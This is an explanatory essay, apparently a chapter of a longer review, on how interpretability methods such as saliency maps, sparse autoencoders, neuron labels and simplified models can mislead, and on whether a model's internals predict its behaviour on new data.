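*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Highlighting the bear's ears is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful picture would highlight specks scattered through the fur, which would look meaningless to the ranger because the detector relies on something people cannot see. Carter's sufficient pixels look meaningless for the same reason.

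Jacovi and Goldberg warn against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. Measuring how well people perform with the explanations is no better a test, which they illustrate with an imagined program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, although the highlighting does not reflect how the model works.

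One test that doesn't involve people is to delete parts of the input. Let f be the model's confidence in its answer, x the whole text and S the words that an explanation marks as important. If the explanation is faithful, then

f(x) − f(x without S) should be large, and f(x) − f(S alone) should be small.

Suppose the model's confidence falls from 90% to 30% when the marked words are removed, but only to 85% when everything else is removed. The explanation passes both tests. However, the method assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, which is false for texts like the beer review with three sufficient groups of words. Deleting one of those groups may change nothing even if the model uses it.

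Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simple enough to read can be faithful for every input, because it has to leave something out. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only test it indirectly and their conclusions vary between tasks and models.

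### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map colours each pixel of a picture by how much it supposedly matters to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient for each pixel. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a model with different weights gets a different map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether popular saliency methods depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. Randomising the weights removes what the network learned about birds, so a map that explained how the trained network recognised a bird should change completely.

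The plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. But the maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. They looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", which may be why people trusted these maps.

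Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness gave a mixed result when the weights were randomised. Suppose four pixels have brightness (0, 1, 1, 0). With trained weights of (2, 3, −1, 4), the map is (0, 3, −1, 0). With random weights of (−1, −2, 2, 1), it is (0, −2, 2, 0). Both maps highlight the two bright pixels and leave the dark ones blank, but the signs are reversed. Similarly, in real networks, the shape of the bird stayed visible after randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

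In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer.

A method that passes these checks may still be unfaithful in other ways. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites Yona and Greenfeld, who later showed that the result of the weight test depends on the data and should not be the only basis for comparing methods.

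### A shortcut that heat maps exposed

Heat maps have also led researchers to real faults. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the usual test. The researchers divided each classifier's score among the pixels, so that

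R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x),

where R₁ to R_d are the shares of the d pixels and f(x) is the score. For some horse pictures, the neural network's score came mainly from the horse and rider, but the older classifier's came from the bottom left corner. That corner contained a tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and nobody had noticed.

The researchers then checked the explanation by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

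People cannot inspect thousands of heat maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts them into groups. This revealed that the neural network had a shortcut too. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, mostly with plain blue in the aeroplane pictures. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The team had missed this when they looked through the maps by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's answers.

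### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how reliably explanations help people discover that a model relies on a shortcut. They planted shortcuts in the training pictures for three tasks: estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one category. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other pictures made the model predict that category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

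They compared saliency maps with a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.75 |

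The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, so an engineer relying on them could reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

On untagged X-rays, the gradient maps from the two models were only weakly similar, so they showed some sign of a difference. But an engineer normally has only one model and no sound version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may reveal unknown shortcuts.

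Adebayo's team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
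|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores lowered people's willingness to recommend the faulty model only to the middle of the scale. People rejected it only when they had both a warning and concept scores, which measure the effect of concepts the user names, such as "tag". Influential training pictures made people equally doubtful about both models.

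Adebayo's results are consistent with the discovery of the horse tags, because the tags were visible in the pictures the researchers examined, and the researchers edited pictures to check whether the model relied on them. The results suggest that an engineer who looks only at untagged pictures, or who faces a shortcut as subtle as a blur, may never suspect a problem.

### A neuron with several meanings

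Researchers also explain language models by labelling their parts. A common method is to find the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

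To see how common this was, the researchers chose neurons at random and collected the ten sentences that most activated each one in each of four datasets. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it contained these top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were real, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Random directions in activation space showed patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

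Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and have something in common, but in another dataset, a different group of sentences will be furthest along that direction. Some patterns do hold across datasets. The researchers looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. They found this trend for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels, but only about 6% had a trend in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

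A label based on one dataset is therefore a guess about the others. "Questions about songs" could describe well when neuron 221 is active on Quora and still be useless for predicting when it will be active on other datasets.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known recent method tries to avoid this problem by looking for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, x, as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

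x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Each d is a direction, each z is the strength of that direction, and training keeps most of the z's at zero for any one input. If the superposition hypothesis is right and a model stores many features as overlapping directions, the autoencoder should be able to separate them.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction was active for both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Changing the strength of such directions changed the model's output in ways that fitted the directions' labels. But the researchers acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the directions faithfully capture what the model computes.

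Researchers usually grade the labels automatically. A language model writes a description of each direction, then uses it to predict which new texts will activate that direction (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). The score is the share of correct predictions, which measures how well people could understand the direction, not whether the original model learned it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test used on saliency maps to this score and found that autoencoders for models with random weights can score surprisingly close to those for trained models.

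Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed an autoencoder's directions or activation patterns at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. For making targeted changes to the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

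The directions also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point and its training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders differing only in their starting point shared just 30% of their 131,000 directions. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report from 2024, looked for the direction that makes a small chat model refuse harmful requests. An autoencoder trained on web text could not represent it with a few understandable directions, but one trained on chats did much better. Engineers who used only the first autoencoder could have missed a direction that is important to the model's safety.

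A direction can also have a sensible label but not work reliably on new material. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested directions for detecting whether a question is answerable. The directions worked inconsistently on other kinds of question, and on familiar kinds they did worse than simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

Some of these problems may be fixable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that separate training runs produce more of the same directions when they use more data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared directions with concepts that people had marked in pictures, and some of its measures clearly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Better tests are possible, but a high score on the usual tests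 is weak evidence that a direction is part of how the model works.

### Simplified stand-ins

Another way to explain a model is to simplify part of it until people can follow what it does. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on new data. They trained small language models on strings of brackets such as ([]{}), where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

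The researchers then simplified the attention step, in which the model selects the earlier brackets relevant to the next one. They reduced the 32 numbers used for this to the four combinations that vary most. The simplified model almost always gave the same answer as the original on familiar arrangements, but on new ones it often went wrong where the original was right. Its four numbers seemed to capture rough properties, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the finer detail that the original needed for harder strings.

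A simplified version of a model can also make the model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, the simplified version matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

A similar gap appeared in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions matched the original models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for characters in names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on those characters to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so new data does not always expose the difference.

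Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, offer a possible reason. They trained networks to report two facts about a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in their activations.

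Suppose a network stores an easy fact e and a hard fact h, each +1 or −1, as the pair (3e, h). The first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. Keeping only the first number retains 90% of the variance but loses h completely, even though the network can easily use h. In a real network, the two combinations of activations that varied most were enough to recover the easy fact perfectly, but recovering the hard one required at least four. A plot of the top two would suggest that the network had learned only the easy fact.

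Networks sometimes represent a harder feature more strongly than an easier one. In some image experiments, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Whether a feature is easy or hard to learn, how strongly a network represents it is a poor guide to how much the network's answers depend on it.

### Proposed standards

Lee and colleagues want explanations of models to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods:

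| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts chose, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. Probing means training a simple classifier to read a property from a model's activations. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but no method gets a clear "yes" for prediction, which someone facing new data needs most.

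According to Lee and colleagues, experiments that alter a model's internal features often fall short because altering one feature can affect several behaviours, the same change may work on some inputs but not on similar ones, and different features can each appear to control the same behaviour.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour, rather than only describe the finished model. They propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Their example of a good prediction is one Darwin made in 1862. After seeing an orchid with nectar almost 30 centimetres down, he predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it.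 Others found the moth over four decades later.

They add that good predictions are necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since someone could fit a curve to past results without knowing what causes them. This is a reasonable standard for a science of AI, but an engineer deciding whether to use a model may need only the prediction, and may have no access to the training process.

Most current explanations have not met either standard. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of models' internal workings come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that researchers may extend such explanations beyond what the evidence supports, especially when they assume that a mechanism in a model reflects one in nature.

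An individual explanation can still be better supported than the method that produced it. The explanation "this classifier uses the source tag" would have been disproved if cutting out the tag had changed nothing, and it correctly predicted the classifier's answer for a Ferrari with a tag. It may not be true of another classifier trained on the same photographs, so a scientist studying how such shortcuts arise would want to test several. The evidence from this one is already a good reason not to use it.

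## Predicting behaviour on new data from a model's internals

Researchers who knew that a classifier relied on a source tag could predict that it would call a tagged Ferrari a horse. A more ambitious aim is to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar data after studying it only on familiar data. This is the strongest form of the claim that understanding a model helps predict how it generalises.

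### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, first posted in July 2025, Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. A model could use either of two rules:

- **Counting:** accept the string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** accept it if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

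Both rules accept (()) and both reject (())). The training strings were all like these, so they gave no reason to prefer one rule. The rules disagree about ))((())(, which did not belong to the training distribution:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

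The count ends at 0, so the counting rule accepts the string. The nesting rule rejects it because the count falls below 0 at positions 1, 2, 3 and 7.

The 270 models had one to three layers and differed in their training settings and random seeds. All of them got at least 99% of familiar strings right. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 new strings on which the rules disagree. Of the models, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. The other 176 fell in between.

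Another 18 models followed a third rule, accepting a new string if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings a model should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

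### Attention heads that track nesting

A transformer's attention heads control how much each position in a text draws on the others. Each head gives the available positions weights that add up to 1. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the marker that ends the string, where the model gives its answer.

They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. Let a(j) be the weight that a head gives to position j. The head tracks violations in a string if there is a threshold t such that either

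a(j) ≥ t for every violation and for no other position,

or the reverse. For example, a head might give the eight positions in the table weights of 0.21, 0.22, 0.20, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.19 and 0.01, with the rest going to the start and end markers. A threshold of 0.1 picks out exactly positions 1, 2, 3 and 7. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

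Almost all hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to non-violations. About nine in ten of the models with hierarchical heads had at least one sign-matching head.

No one-layer model had a hierarchical head on familiar strings, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. Of all the deeper models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head. These figures are a little flattering, because two-layer models tended towards nesting anyway. Li and colleagues therefore also tested predictions on models they had held back, using the AUC (the chance of ranking a random nesting model above a random other model):

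| Information used | AUC, random held-back models | AUC, unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If researchers have already seen models with the same settings, they can predict the rule best from the settings alone. The internals become useful when the settings are new. But the simple statistics, such as the largest weight a head gives to any position, predicted the rule as well as the hierarchical heads did, although they don't measure nesting. Information from inside a model can therefore help with prediction even if nobody has interpreted it.

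### A head that predicts a rule and works against it

To test whether the heads caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues made every attention head in each model give equal weight to all earlier positions. This weakened the nesting rule in models with violation-detecting heads, as we would expect if those heads helped to apply it, but strengthened the rule in models with sign-matching heads. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts nesting, even though the heads suppress it.

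This surprising result depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When the researchers instead used behaviour on familiar strings, as anyone predicting behaviour on new data must, flattening the attention tended to weaken nesting for both types of head. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones.

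Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). An engineer who tested this ablation only on familiar data would conclude that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that models may have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on new data.

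### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause, which are the same word in every training sentence. The two auxiliaries are different words in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

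In 59 of the models, at least one head in the first three layers reliably gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of its attention on familiar sentences. The published precision (76%) and recall (85%) imply that about 45 of these 59 models mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head. The head is therefore useful evidence of whether a model follows the rule, but predictions based on it would be wrong for about 22 of the 79 models. Ablating these heads changed average performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so here the heads predicted performance but had little effect on it on average.

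Li and colleagues call them "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads, but the main auxiliary always comes first in the familiar sentences, so a head that tracked the first auxiliary would look the same there. The neuron that could detect either doctors or men was ambiguous in the same way. The heads predicted behaviour better than chance despite this ambiguity.

### Addition on a circle

In these experiments, the researchers predicted which rule a model would follow without fully explaining how it applied the rule. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a small network's method in much more detail. The network does modular addition, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

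The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

The network's weights look like an arbitrary table of numbers. Nanda and colleagues made sense of them by breaking them down into sine and cosine waves, which revealed the following method:

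1. Place each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, which the network stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Add the two angles using the school formulas, such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. Do this on several circles with different values of w, and add the scores.

On a clock face, w is 30°. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same position as 30°, so the answer is 1. With one circle, the neighbouring answers score almost as well as the correct one. A second circle, on which each number is 150° further round than the last, helps to separate them:

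| Possible answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The correct answer's lead over the next-best answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda's network mainly used five circles. When the researchers kept only the waves for these circles in its output, its loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carried those waves from the network's activations, it did worse than it would have by giving every answer equal probability.

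This explains why the network generalises. A memorised answer doesn't help with a new pair, but each number appears in dozens of training pairs, so the network can learn its position on the circles. Once the network has placed every number correctly, the same formulas work for all pairs, including those it was not trained on.

However, the test pairs came from the same table as the training pairs, so this was in-distribution generalisation. The network cannot take a number outside the table, such as 500, as input. The explanation shows why the network succeeds, but we can check whether it succeeds by testing all 12,769 pairs directly.

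Examining the network's internals was more useful for spotting the improvement early. Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' waves from the output at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. If the network had only memorised those pairs, this should have made little difference. The loss with the waves removed began to rise after about 1,400 passes, although performance on the test pairs did not improve until about 9,400. The researchers could detect the general method long before it showed in the test results, but only because they already knew which waves the finished network used. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that a network's random starting weights determine which waves it uses, so a new network would need its own analysis.

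### Other methods for the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda's method the Clock and described another, the Pizza. A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. It should therefore have trouble with pairs of numbers that are opposite each other. On a clock face, for example, the average of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the first pair should give 8 and the second 10.

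To test this explanation, Zhong and colleagues left a network with only one of its circles. Its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The explanation had predicted which sums a damaged network would get wrong, although the weakness was largely hidden in the complete network.

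Later researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single, more general method. In this method, each wave narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the network picks the number the groups have in common. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined Zhong's own Clock network and found the arrangement of activations they expected from a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

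*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows why it is hard to settle this by fitting formulas. In artificial data made with either method, the other method's waves still explained 81% of the variation, so a good fit can support the wrong explanation. This matters little for predicting the answers of an undamaged network that gets every sum right, but it matters for predicting the effects of altering the network.

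A method can also look uninterpretable just because researchers have read it wrongly. Earlier studies of multiplication with remainders found no simple pattern in the networks' waves. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) rearranged the numbers so that multiplication became addition. For example, after division by 7, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4. We can therefore multiply 2 by 4 by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves 1, the same remainder as 8. Nguyen's network used 113 instead of 7. None of its 512 neurons matched a single wave in the usual order, but 496 did after the rearrangement. The network had already generalised perfectly, so the rearrangement changed only the researcher's understanding of it.

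### Predicting which answers will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer particular questions correctly. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that models do this partly by representing whether the right name came first or second. Huang and colleagues used this knowledge as follows:

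1. Run the model on a new sentence and copy the part of its activations that represents the position of the name.
2. Insert that part into the model while it processes other sentences that it normally completes correctly.
3. Count how often the model now gives the name in the copied position.

If the copied position is "first" and another sentence mentions Anna and then Tom, the model should answer "Anna". The more often this works, the more likely it is that the model used its normal method on the new sentence and answered correctly.

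The researchers compared this with the model's confidence, and with a simple classifier that had learned to recognise mistakes from the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows the AUC for half of the ten changes they tried, using the best version of the confidence score in each case:

| Task and change | Confidence | Simple classifier | Copying activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
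| Complete a sentence with a name, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | Over 0.99 |
| Recall a fact, with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Follow an instruction, in a longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Copying activations gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was smaller on the exam, which covers many subjects and which the model answers using a method that researchers know only a small part of.

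This is good evidence that features which cause a model's answers can predict its behaviour on new data better than features which merely accompany those answers. But the method needs the new question, though not the right answer, and has to run the model many times, whereas Li and colleagues predicted each model's rule from familiar strings alone. Huang and colleagues also found that some early activations strongly affected the answers but were poor predictors of mistakes, perhaps because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

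### A failure derived from attention patterns

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used an explanation to find a failure that few testers would have thought to look for. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. Suppose the lines hold about 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" fits, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line before that word. This is harder for a language model than for a person because the model receives text as numbered tokens, which don't show how long a line is.

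The researchers found that the model keeps a count of the characters since the last line break. Some heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines, and later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. When the researchers replaced the count with the one for a different position, the model changed its decision about the line break.

They then looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, the symbol "@@" marks a place where counting might need to restart, and heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to "@@" instead. This suggested that "@@" would also disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers put it into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had.

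As a check, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most made a line break somewhat less likely but left it as the model's top prediction. A few disrupted that prediction badly, and most of these were symbols from code. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. These results come from one passage, so we don't know how often the failure occurs elsewhere. But the researchers predicted a specific mistake from the mechanism before observing it, which is stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

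An explanation of this kind may also hold for only some inputs. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a language model's character counts as points along a helix. For counts from 20 to 150, the helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the relevant activations. When the range was extended to 300, this fell to 18%. Someone who had studied only short lines would have been misled about how the model represents long ones.

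### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues compare their approach to instrumentalism, the view that science aims to predict observations, not to reveal hidden truths. On this view, it doesn't matter that sign-matching heads suppress nesting, as long as we can use them to predict which models will use nesting. Other sciences rely on such correlations. Geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without assuming that the hair causes it.

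Realists reply that a good explanation should identify what produces the behaviour, for practical as well as philosophical reasons. A correlation found in one group of models may not hold in another, and the hierarchical heads became less reliable under new training settings. An engineer who wants to repair a model also needs to know the cause. Strengthening the sign-matching heads because they predict nesting, for example, would probably weaken the nesting rule.

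The helix study gives another example of how a measure that indicates good performance can be a poor training target. One version of the model was trained further to make its activations follow an ideal helix, while another was trained on the line-breaking task itself. The first followed the helix more closely (93% of the variation against 73%), but its average error was larger (7.3 characters against 4.6).

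Causal tests have weaknesses too. In the bracket models, the effects of ablation on familiar strings gave little indication of its effects on new ones. Repairs are also harder because changing a feature can have inconsistent effects, as Lee and colleagues describe.

The right aim depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two bracket models needs only a sign that has worked for similar models. Someone who wants to change a model, or use it in conditions unlike those where that sign has worked, has more need to know the cause. Gurnee's team could anticipate the trouble with "@@" because they knew what the heads contributed to the count. They could not have learned which symbol to try from a correlation across many models.

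### Larger models

The bracket experiment depended on conditions that engineers seldom have. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of models and could check which rule each one followed. A company with one large model doesn't have hundreds to compare, so it can't learn in this way which internal signs go with which behaviour. It also may not know the possible rules. Even in the bracket experiment, where the researchers designed the data around two rules, some models used a third.

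Some mechanisms recur across models, which would reduce the need for a new population each time. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, with several random seeds for each. In the larger models, these heads appeared earlier in training and became stronger. This is encouraging for a simple mechanism that almost any language model could use, but it gives little evidence about complicated or rare ones.

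Results from small networks can also mislead us about larger ones. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-ten mechanism for ordinary sums, months and weekdays. We might have predicted a circle of 12 for months and a circle of 7 for weekdays after seeing a small network add on a circle. That prediction would have been wrong about how the larger model works, even if both models gave the right answer.

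The work is also slow. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer, and they note that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Gurnee and colleagues say their geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for quantities people already know how to measure, such as the length of a line. In their survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) rate the scalability of such methods as medium to low and list poor performance on shifted data as the methods' main limitation.

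Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3-8B date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The predictions also concerned narrow behaviour, such as the next line break or a single answer. An agent that works on a program for hours makes thousands of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. To predict the result from the agent's internals, researchers would have to know which mechanisms it will use in situations that do not yet exist when they examine it.
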